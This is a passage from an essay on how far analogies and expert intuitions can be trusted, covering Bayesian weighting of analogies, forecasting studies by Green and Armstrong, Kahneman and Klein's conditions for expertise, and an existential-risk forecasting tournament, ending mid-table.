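Crowther and colleagues object that the argument begs the question. Hawking radiation follows if black holes obey the equations Hawking used, but physicists are trying to find out whether they do. Laboratory experiments can show only that systems which obey the equations radiate. They think putting the argument into probabilities does not help, because the model assumes from the outset that X has some bearing on black holes. If we allow that assumption, enough laboratory work could make us more and more confident about black holes without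 our ever observing one.

They compare this with a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious, perhaps even the population of China as a whole. A dualist disagrees but gives functionalism a 1 percent chance of being true. On the Bayesian model, each conscious human the dualist meets should make it slightly more probable that China is conscious. The dualist would object that meeting humans has nothing to do with the question.

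This argument concerns the formula's second factor. If X makes no difference to whether Hawking's model is accurate for black holes, that factor is zero and no number of experiments will help. Crowther and colleagues are right that no laboratory can measure the factor, but that doesn't show that it is zero. *What's so special about black hole simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2025) points out that Galileo had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the Moon as it does on Earth. Nobody had confirmed this, and it would be odd to say that his observations therefore gave no support to the existence of lunar mountains.

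Nappo and Cangiotti are also cautious. The main theoretical argument for X holds only under certain conditions, and nobody has shown that black holes meet them. If X starts at 10 percent in the illustration instead of 50, the first experiment raises M by 6 percentage points rather than 12. Nappo and Cangiotti conclude that the experiments give real but limited support, and that significant confirmation would have to come from something like direct observation. This seems the most reasonable position. A person's confidence in the link between source and target limits how much experiments on the source can support a belief about the target, but even low confidence allows some support.

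Better evidence about the target could raise the limit on how far an analogy should move a belief. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) argues that this applies to laboratory models of the expanding universe, because the relevant theory is already well tested in the universe itself. Crowther and colleagues are less sure about those tests, which depend on a disputed account of the early universe. At least one rival account makes the same currently measurable predictions without the theory.

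### Adding up several analogies

Most people weighing an analogy have only a few comparisons and a rough sense of how good each one is, with no laboratory to test them. Bayes' rule is still useful, mainly because it shows which mistakes are large. All figures below are illustrative.

A claim with a 10 percent probability has odds of 1 to 9. An analogy with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. The claim is now substantially more likely, but still probably false. If the ratio is hard to judge, one can try a range. A ratio of 1.5 gives 14 percent, and a ratio of 6 gives 40 percent.

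Now suppose that there are three such analogies. If they are independent, we multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = \frac{27}{9} = 3$$

Odds of 3 to 1 are 75 percent, so three modest analogies have made an unlikely claim likely. But independence is a strong condition, because it means that whether we suppose the claim is true or false, knowing about one source would not help us guess what happened in the others.

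Analogies often fail this condition. Someone could compare nanotubes with three asbestos minerals. If all three cause cancer because the body cannot clear long, durable fibres, a person who understood the first case would have half expected the other two. The extra cases still add some evidence, because they make it less likely that the first mineral was an exception. If the three analogies together multiply the odds by 4, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. Treating them as independent would have multiplied the odds by 27 and given 75 percent.

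The same limit appeared with the black holes, where physicists learned more about X from each new laboratory system but nothing about whether X was enough. One way to check for this limit is to ask whether a single discovery would undermine all the analogies at once. If the body turned out to clear long nanotubes, every comparison with asbestos would fail, so those comparisons should count as little more than one. An argument from a different mechanism, such as that some nanotubes contain a chemical known to damage DNA, would still hold and should count separately.

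Comparisons that count against the belief belong in the same calculation, with ratios below 1. Many should have little effect. The comparison between nanotubes and graphite, for example, left out the shape of the fibres, so its ratio was close to 1 and it should hardly have lowered anyone's estimate.

### Allowing for the search

People rarely come across analogies at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the presentation of an analogical argument is "always partisan", because advocates stress the similarities and critics the differences. The choice of which case to compare is partisan too, because history and nature contain so many cases that a motivated person can usually find one that fits.

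Suppose an advocate would find a fitting analogy with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for hearing the analogy is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a claim with a prior probability of 10 percent rises only to about 10.5 percent. Analogies from three independent advocates would raise it to less than 12 percent. In this example, an advocate's failed search would be more informative. It has a probability of 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false, so it would lower the claim's probability from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

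This discount applies when a listener knows only that someone has produced a fitting analogy. Examining the analogy may tell the listener more. Perhaps advocates can nearly always find a case that looks similar, whether or not their claim is true. But they might find one with a well-understood mechanism and no critical disanalogy only 30 percent of the time when the claim is true and 10 percent when it is false. An analogy that passes those checks has a ratio of 3 again, even though the advocate searched for it. The advocate's motives matter less when the standard is hard to meet by searching.

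It also helps to ask how the advocate found the case and what others they considered. Better still, one can choose a rule for selecting cases before looking at how any of them turned out, which comes close to building a reference class. The same applies to our own analogies, because someone who thinks of five historical parallels and remembers the one that suits them has searched selectively without noticing.

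### When direct evidence takes over

A 2026 forum post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, compares two arguments that start from the fact that most wars have had fewer than a million casualties. The first concludes that the next war will probably have fewer than a million. This is a sensible starting estimate, and one can improve it by looking only at modern wars or by allowing for a particular conflict that seems likely. The second concludes that the war between Russia and Ukraine has had fewer than a million casualties. The post calls this absurd because we have evidence about that war itself, and almost any such evidence will outweigh what we know about wars in general.

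Bayes' rule shows why this is usually right. Suppose 95 percent of past wars killed fewer than a million people, which gives odds of 19 to 1 that the war in question did too. Then hospital and burial records arrive that are 500 times as probable if it killed more than a million. The odds that it killed fewer are now 19 to 500, a probability of less than 4 percent. Someone who knew no history and started at even odds would now put that probability at 0.2 percent. Either starting point leads to confidence that the toll passed a million, so using the reference class makes little difference.

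But the result depends on the figure of 500. If the only evidence is a statement from one of the armies, that statement might be only twice as likely if the total passed a million as if it didn't. The odds would then still be 19 to 2, or about 90 percent, that the total was below a million. Poor direct evidence should be combined with the reference class rather than replace it. The post says that almost any direct evidence will do, which underrates the possibility that the evidence is poor.

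Excellent direct evidence can also come from the wrong conditions. Muller's two-year rat study gave direct evidence about only very short nanotubes, so the asbestos analogy remained the better guide for long ones. Dardashti and colleagues describe researchers who wanted to know how well the iron in the Earth's core conducts heat. They squeezed samples between diamonds and heated them with a laser to match the pressures and temperatures inside planets, rather than run an easy bench test on ordinary iron. The samples were still not the core, but they matched it in the respects that seemed to matter.

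The forum post is about artificial intelligence. Its author thinks that a broad comparison between evolution and the training of AI systems may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but that researchers can now study trained systems, and that even poor evidence from them is much better. That is hard to dispute for questions about the systems they have studied. For a more capable system, or one working in untested circumstances, today's results are evidence about the source of an analogy, not its target. That source may well be much closer to the target than evolution is, but someone still has to show that whatever produced the behaviour in the tests will also be at work in the new case.

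## Checking how well forecasts from analogies have done

People who assign a likelihood ratio to an analogy are usually guessing. They could guess better with data on how often forecasts from analogies come true. A few researchers have collected such data, mostly in small studies, by asking experts to forecast from analogies and counting how many forecasts were right.

### Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts

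Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, suspected that people who forecast by analogy find one case that supports what they already expect and then stop looking. They tested a procedure meant to prevent this:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, ideally at least five of them.
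3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. Each expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and picks the possible outcome closest to what happened in the analogy.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule. In the study, this was the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had rated most similar.

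The forecast is made by applying a rule to information from experts, who are thought to know useful things about past cases but to be unreliable at combining them.

In an earlier version with the same title, Green and Armstrong (2004) describe the eight conflicts, all of them real. In one, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. In others, a telecommunications company made a hostile takeover bid, nurses threatened to strike, and artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. The experts read at most two pages about each conflict and chose from a list of three to six outcomes. The researchers disguised some of the conflicts and discarded eight responses from experts who recognised one anyway.

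| Forecasts | Number | Correct (average across conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, one analogy only | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The procedure was more accurate than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts, but two conflicts account for about three-quarters of the gain. Accuracy rose from 50 to 92 percent in the dispute over the dam, and from 18 to 57 percent in a pay dispute in professional sport. In the other six conflicts, accuracy averaged 36 percent with the procedure and 31 percent without it. Only one of the 12 structured forecasts about the takeover was right.

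The unaided experts were free to think of similar cases, and many probably did, so the study tested the value of using analogies in a structured way rather than the value of using them at all. The researchers also did not assign experts to the methods at random. The analogy questionnaire took more work, so the people who completed it may have been more careful or better informed.

The 60 percent figure needs particular caution. It comes from about three forecasts per conflict, so changing a single forecast could move the average by four percentage points. If 14 of 23 forecasts in a simple random sample were correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 78 percent. Green and Armstrong also divided the forecasts in several other ways, and a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will often find an impressive one by luck. An expert who can name two similar disputes and has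 lived through one may also know more about such disputes, and might have forecast well without the procedure.

More experience in general did not seem to help. Among experts using structured analogies, those with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared the 106 unaided expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found the experts little better.

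There is some evidence for using a rule to make the forecast. After rating their analogies, the experts made their own forecasts, and 42 percent of these were correct. In 22 cases they went against their own analogies. A quarter of those forecasts were right, while the rule would have been right in 45 percent of those cases. But the choice of rule matters. Green and Armstrong tried four others that pooled all the analogies, and these were right only 39 or 40 percent of the time.

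### Later tests

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to forecast the effects of two policies in a European Union country. One subsidised laptops for students, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgment. Another twenty recalled and rated analogies before making the final forecast themselves. Across five questions, the average error was 95 percent of the true value without analogies and 87 percent with them, a relative improvement of 8.4 percent.

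That improvement depends on one question, which asked how many weeks it would take for half of the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. The answer was 3.5 weeks. The unaided experts missed it by 7.5 weeks on average and the analogy group by 5.1. On the other four questions together, the analogy group's average error was 72 percent, compared with 65 percent for the unaided experts.

Error rates can differ widely even between groups using the same method. The ten members of a third group were to revise their forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's answers, but their first forecasts, made with unaided judgment, had an average error of about 76 percent. The two unaided groups therefore differed by 19 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the original unaided group and the analogy group. Five experts who pooled their analogies over dinner had the lowest error, 43 percent,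 but all five had a high level of expertise, and there was only one such group.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked them three questions about it. Two were so easy that everyone got them right. For the third, students chose from five bands to predict what share of the mission's five scientific objectives it would achieve, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Unaided students were right 23 percent of the time, students using analogies 27 percent, and discussion groups 57 percent.

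The same students used each method in turn over about a week. They had 5 minutes for unaided judgment, 15 minutes for analogies and a long meeting with internet access for the group forecast, so extra time and the chance to reconsider could explain the improvement. The higher percentage for analogies may not reflect any improvement. The percentages for unaided judgment and analogies, 22.64 and 27.27, correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, although the paper gives the second number of students as 45. If those are the actual counts, the percentage rose only because fewer students took part the second time.

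Other evidence is mixed. According to Litsiou and colleagues, Armstrong and Green calculated in 2018 that structured analogies cut errors by an average of 40 percent in ten comparisons, but those comparisons came from only three studies. Green and Armstrong mention a 1993 marketing study in which a structured method of forecasting sales from similar past promotions did no better than an expert buyer. Structured analogies probably help somewhat when experts know several relevant cases well, but how much they help is very uncertain.

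A larger test in 2025 used language models in place of people. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different prompts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

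$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. Prompting them to consider how a similar past event had unfolded improved the score by 0.002, and prompting them to use several reference classes improved it by 0.004, but neither gain was statistically significant. Prompting them to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved it by 0.011 in the main analysis, which was also not significant. A simpler analysis found a significant gain of 0.016 for the same prompt. These results are weak evidence about people and may not hold for newer models. The models may also have been drawing on similar events without being told to.

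Language models may be more useful for finding analogies. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* describes an experiment in which 199 people and eight models had to match business problems with stories that shared their causal structure. Even with a hint that a story might help, people found only 20 to 40 percent of the valid matches, though 70 to 75 percent of the matches they made were valid. With the hint, the models found nearly all the valid matches but also accepted many spurious ones. So a person could ask a model for a long list of possible analogies and check each one for a connecting mechanism.

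### Analogies in government

Officials seldom follow any such procedure. In 1992 the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong published *Analogies at War*, a study of American decisions about Vietnam in 1965. According to Green and Armstrong, Khong concluded that most early decisions in the war rested on forecasts from analogies. The book's subtitle names three of the sources: Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu. Korea, where American troops had helped to stop the North from conquering the South, seems to favour fighting. So does Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands in 1938. Dien Bien Phu, the battle that ended France's own war in Vietnam, seems to favour staying out.

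In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May collected many cases in which American officials misjudged what foreign leaders would do because they chose unsuitable analogies or analysed them badly. They also recommended a more structured way of using history.

Structure might prevent mistakes like one the US Environmental Protection Agency made when it approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. Its officials looked only at the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site, and treated its lack of disasters as evidence of safety. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil. The spill shows that this one comparison could not support the officials' conclusion, though it does not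 prove that refusing the Eastport refinery would have been right.

Historical casework like this can show which analogies officials considered, and sometimes how an analogy affected the options they took seriously, but it can't show how often analogies mislead. Writers who want to teach better decision-making have good reason to pick decisions that went badly, and historians may find nothing to explain when an official's analogy worked. It is also hard to tell whether an official reached a decision because of an analogy or used the analogy to defend a decision already made. And nobody can test whether the advisers of 1965 would have forecast any better if they had ignored Korea and Munich.

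In an experiment like Green and Armstrong's, researchers can count how often each method succeeds and fails. But the experts in that experiment worked from two pages of text, chose from a list of outcomes they were given, and had nothing to gain from a particular answer. A minister's advisers have to work out the possible outcomes themselves, and often want a particular option to be chosen. The experiment therefore can't show how well the procedure would work in a cabinet meeting. The historical cases suggest that it would be worth trying there, because they involve people looking no further than one source, which the procedure is meant to prevent.

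### Reference classes

Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience of such work to recall other teams that had taken on similar projects. He said that about 40 percent of those teams had eventually given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He added that the present team was probably below average, and it ended up taking eight years.

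The man already knew all this when he gave his first estimate, but he had been thinking about the plan, not other teams. By going through the similar projects he could recall, including the failures, he turned loose analogies into a reference class. Unlike a single analogy, a reference class gives a frequency or a range of outcomes.

The story is memorable partly because the class was so accurate, so it is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, which Green and Armstrong describe. The psychologists asked 123 people to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. People who first thought about similar past tasks were less over-optimistic, especially if they also described how those tasks related to the new one. The proportion who finished before their predicted time was twice as high in this group. Recalling past cases can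 therefore reduce optimism, but the result doesn't show that the predictions became more accurate in general, because anyone can finish early by predicting a very late date. A short assignment is also very different from a railway or a power station, although large investments suffer from the same optimism. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo wrote in 2014 that those finished on schedule and within budget are probably the exception.

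A harder problem is that every case belongs to many classes, and forecasts can be much more accurate in some of those classes than in others. Suppose an expert uses Green and Armstrong's procedure to forecast the outcome of a hostile takeover, thinks of two analogies, and has direct experience of the closer one. The new forecast fits three classes of forecast from their study. Of all 97 structured forecasts, 46 percent were right, compared with 60 percent of the 23 from experts like this one and 8 percent of the 12 about a takeover.

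The classes that most closely resemble the new case contain few cases, and sometimes fewer than they seem to. All 12 takeover forecasts were about the same bid, so they count as one outcome that surprised nearly everybody rather than 12 separate failures. The class of 23 has the weaknesses already described. About 46 percent is probably the most sensible starting point for this expert, perhaps a little higher to account for the two analogies.

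Some classes are easier to defend than others, though no rule settles every choice. A feature should narrow the class only if there is reason to think it affects the outcome. For carbon nanotubes, "long, durable fibres" is therefore a better class than "things made of carbon". It also helps to test each rule for choosing a class on older cases to see which would have given the best forecasts. If two classes still give different estimates, one can work out what to do under each. A manager who would buy respirators whether the risk was 5 or 40 percent does not need to choose between the estimates.

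### Scoring a single analogy

People often say that an analogy has a good record because they remember it getting several things right. To find out whether that is true, someone has to keep score from the start:

1. Write down every prediction that follows from the analogy before anyone knows the outcomes, including the dull and awkward ones. Each needs a deadline and a test that a critic would accept. "Long nanotubes will cause mesothelioma in rats within two years" is specific enough, but "nanotubes may be the next asbestos" is not.
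2. Give each prediction a probability.
3. Write down what a simple baseline predicts for the same questions. This could be the frequency in a reference class, or the assumption that nothing will change.
4. At each deadline, score the analogy and the baseline together. Keep the misses in the total, and list any prediction that nobody can judge.

Suppose an analogy yields four predictions, each with a probability of 80 percent, and three come true. The Brier score is then (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64)/4, or 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who said 50 percent every time. But if events of this kind happen 75 percent of the time, someone who used only that base rate for every prediction would have scored 0.1875, slightly better than the analogy.

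How much three successes in four support an analogy depends on how often similar predictions made without it come true. The table assumes that the four outcomes are independent.

| Chance that each prediction comes true anyway | Chance of at least three successes in four |
|---|---|
| 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 75% | 74% |
| 90% | 95% |

Even in the second row, where each prediction has a 50 percent chance of being right by luck, nearly a third of worthless analogies would get at least three of four predictions right. An analogy that is right 75 percent of the time has a 42 percent chance of getting exactly three of four right, compared with 25 percent for one that is right half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7, so someone who started out thinking the two success rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 63 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence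 interval for the analogy's true success rate runs from 19 to 99 percent, which excludes very little.

With 30 successes in 40 predictions, the success rate is the same, but the likelihood ratio is about 187. That record would be strong evidence that the analogy predicts better than a coin flip. But an analogy for a new technology rarely yields 40 predictions that anyone can check in time.

Forgotten misses can badly distort a short record. If an analogy's supporters remember three correct predictions out of four but have forgotten four others that failed, the actual record is three in eight. A coin would do at least that well 86 percent of the time. Kodak would also look good at analogies to anyone who remembered only its early success. Its managers successfully modelled their camera and film business on Gillette, which made its money on blades rather than razors. Later they treated digital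 images as if they were like film, a mistake from which the company never recovered, according to *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*

Predictions that depend on the same mechanism overlap, as analogies do. Testing four batches of the same long nanotube is closer to one test of the asbestos analogy than to four. A result on short nanotubes, which the analogy predicts are harmless, would add more to the analogy's track record.

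## Deciding whose intuitions to trust

Track records help in judging people as well as analogies. If somebody has made 40 checkable predictions on a subject and most of them came true, that record is a better reason to trust their intuitions about it than any account they could give of how they think. But few people have such a record, and almost nobody has one for a new situation. The next best test is whether the person has had a chance to learn to judge cases like this one.

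### How two opponents came to agree

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying people whose quick judgments were good. In 1986 he and two colleagues reported on how fire commanders choose a plan when there is no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one plan, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and moved to the next most plausible plan only if they couldn't easily fix the first. After more than ten years of real and imagined fires, the commanders could often tell how flames would spread or when a house was about to collapse.

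As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how they would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his sense of insight into each new candidate was as strong as before. He named this feeling the illusion of validity.

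The two men wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* to find out where they disagreed, and were surprised by how seldom they did. Kahneman and Klein describe their sharpest remaining differences as emotional. Kahneman still enjoyed seeing overconfident experts fail, and Klein still recoiled at the word "bias". They agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions:

1. The person works in a high-validity environment, one with stable links between cues that people can observe and what happens next.
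2. The person has had enough chance to learn those links, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

If intuition is recognition, as Simon held, the first condition follows, because nobody can learn to recognise a pattern that isn't there. A building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, and so does an infant with an infection. Researchers later confirmed the neonatal nurses' cues with nurses at a second hospital and built a training course around them, which is good evidence that the cues were real. But if public information showed that a share was cheap, buyers would already have pushed the price up, so a trader can follow the market for thirty years without finding a reliable cue.

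Validity can be high even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose hands they played well, but better bets pay off over time, so players can learn to make them.

The amount of practice the second condition requires varies a lot. Chess masters need something like 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, mention grandmasters who needed only 3,000. A child can tell dogs from cats after a handful of examples. The quality of the feedback often matters more than the number of hours. Hiring managers learn how the people they hired turned out, but hardly ever how the rejected applicants would have done, so they can't tell whether the cues they used in the interview were any good.

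People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he infected patients because he didn't wash his hands in between. His track record would have looked excellent. It therefore helps to check whether a forecaster with an impressive record influenced the outcomes. An executive who expects a project to fail, and so cuts its budget, may likewise help cause the failure.

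### What the studies of professionals found

Kahneman's scepticism owed a lot to a short book he read in 1955. Its author, the psychologist Paul Meehl, had reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the human judges were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes they predicted ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. A 2000 review of 136 such studies found a less one-sided result. The formula was more accurate in 63 of them, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in 65.

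Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study helps to explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Each patient already had an independent diagnosis. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each scale and used those weights to build a formula that imitated that clinician. When he tested the clinicians and the formulas on new cases, the formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated.

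This result is surprising because the formula contains only what the clinician was already doing. Its advantage is consistency. People often give different answers when they see the same case twice, and the formula never does. So the clinicians did know something useful, but they lost some of its benefit by applying it inconsistently. An easy way to test an expert's hunches before relying on them is to slip in the same case twice, some weeks apart, and see whether the answers match.

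Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that people are simply bad at judgment. The formulas that outperformed clinicians were often wrong too, and they did better mainly where every cue was weak. There was no clear case of clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula picked up. People with enough practice and accurate feedback tend to find strong, simple cues where they exist.

In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on how well experts in different professions perform. He found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group mostly judges things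 that stay the same or follow known laws, while most of the second group has to judge other people's character or predict their behavior.

The two conditions are necessary for skill but don't guarantee it. Baseball scouts watched thousands of players and could see how their careers went, but still paid too much attention to whether a young man looked like an athlete.

The best-known evidence about forecasting comes from Philip Tetlock. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the Cold War contradicted one another about how it was going, and he wondered what "expert" could mean in that case. Over nearly two decades he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts were no better at long-term political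 forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler put them "only marginally" ahead of novices.

Kahneman and Klein think experts fail to predict the course of history because the task is too hard. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that might have been female. If they had been, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, and no expert could have predicted how.

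That seems right about decades, but it is too pessimistic about months. Tetlock later ran tournaments on geopolitical questions, and he and his colleagues called the most accurate two percent of entrants superforecasters. In a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. So the validity of an environment depends partly on how far ahead a person is forecasting.

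### Why confidence is a poor guide

If a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Nearly everyone first thinks it costs 10 cents, and that answer feels as obvious as a right one. About half the students at top American universities give the wrong answer, as do up to 90 percent at less selective ones, although checking takes a few seconds.

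According to Kahneman and Klein, how sure we feel often depends on how consistent our information is rather than on its quality. Weak, repetitive evidence therefore makes us very confident. Someone with three versions of the same analogy will feel surer than someone with one, which is the same mistake as multiplying the versions' likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

When people say they are 90 percent sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. But when American meteorologists gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. Experienced bridge players do almost as well. Both groups state a probability, learn the outcome soon afterwards, and do it again the next day. Knowing how much you know seems to be a skill like any other, with the same two conditions. A person's stated confidence is close to useless unless they have had that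 training.

### Why skill may not carry over

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some parts of their work and poor at others. An auditor may assess accounts receivable very well but miss signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical.

An expert's intuitions can be reliable on one task and unreliable on another that looks almost identical. A financial analyst can learn to value a company, because earnings, debts and market growth are informative and other analysts can check the result. The same facts are less useful for predicting whether the share price will rise, because the price already reflects them. Other limits of expertise appear only in unusual situations. Experienced firefighters may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper whose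 steel has lost its heat shielding, because familiar cues no longer mean what they used to.

Klein points out that good experts often notice when a case doesn't fit the usual pattern, and that structural engineers or weather forecasters will readily say that somebody else knows more about it. Kahneman was thinking of financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who feel competent because they get enough feedback on short-term questions, but get too little on long-term questions to discover that they aren't competent at those. An expert's intuition is more likely to be trustworthy if they can name cases they would refuse to judge.

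### Intuitions that no outcome can check

Everything so far assumes that an outcome will eventually show whether an intuition was correct, but some intuitions can't be checked this way. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that reads ten past three. It is ten past three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most people say she doesn't know what time it is. No later event will show that this judgment is correct, but philosophers have used judgments like it against the theory that knowledge is simply justified true belief.

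In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that we should treat intuition like any other instrument and not trust it until someone has calibrated it. When Galileo saw mountains on the Moon through his telescope, a critic could reasonably suspect that the lenses had produced them. But people could test the telescope on Earth by looking at a distant ship and waiting for it to come in. To test intuitions about knowledge the same way, philosophers would need an independent method of finding out what knowledge is. They don't have one, and Cummins added that if they did, they could use it and wouldn't need the intuitions.

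Ernest Sosa and Alvin Goldman have both made the strongest reply, which is that this standard would also rule out trusting perception and memory. I can check my memory of last Tuesday against my diary, but only by trusting my eyes and remembering how to read and that the diary is mine. Nobody has ever tested perception and memory without relying on either. If every basic source of belief had to pass an independent test before anyone could use it, nobody would know anything.

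This is a good reply to Cummins, but it does not dispose of a weaker demand that Jonathan Weinberg made in 2007. Weinberg doesn't ask for proof from outside that a source is reliable. He asks whether the people who use it have some hope of catching and correcting its mistakes. He lists four things that give such hope:

- Other sources sometimes confirm what it delivers.
- Its results agree with one another, across people and occasions.
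- Its users can tell when it is near its limits, as we know not to trust our eyes in the dark.
- Someone has a theory of how it works that explains when it will succeed and fail.

Eyesight does well on all four, so Weinberg's test doesn't lead to general scepticism. He thinks philosophers' verdicts on unusual cases do badly, and some evidence supports him. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people read a set of moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, and that professional philosophers were affected about as much as anyone else. The evidence is more favourable for verdicts on the stopped clock and similar stories. Weinberg and two colleagues reported in 2001 that East Asian and Western students judged such stories differently, but later studies mostly failed to reproduce the difference, and a 2017 study by Edouard Machery and colleagues found broad agreement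 across Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. But agreement is only one item on the list, and people all over the world can share the same error, as they do with optical illusions.

Timothy Williamson argues that we judge that the woman doesn't know the time using the same ability we use to judge whether a witness knew who robbed the shop or was only guessing. On his view, there is no special faculty of intuition to test. A prankster could stop a real clock tomorrow, and we would judge that case as we judge any other everyday event.

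For the clock, this seems correct. But the reply is weaker for strange cases, because we developed the ability on ordinary ones. We have spent our lives judging who knows things and who doesn't, and have often learned that we were wrong about somebody. None of us has practised judging whether the population of China, organised in the right way, would be conscious. So even when we don't expect an outcome to check a judgment against, we can still ask how far the new case is from the ones we learned on. The verdict on the clock therefore deserves a fair amount of trust, but the verdict on China deserves very little.

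### Experts and superforecasters on new technology

The outcome of a forecast about the year 2100 will come too late to teach the forecaster anything. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on nuclear weapons, disease, artificial intelligence (AI) or climate. They answered 172 questions, exchanged arguments for four months, and could earn money by persuading one another.

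In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

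Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that supported their own views once the risk of embarrassment was remote. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone can consistently expect little to happen in the next three years and still expect a disaster later in the century.

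There are other reasons not to treat the experts' 6 percent as a measurement. The experts were hard to recruit, and 51 percent dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, which is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be far larger than the gap between 1 and 6 percent.

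By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of competition mathematics, exam knowledge and reading comprehension.

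| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
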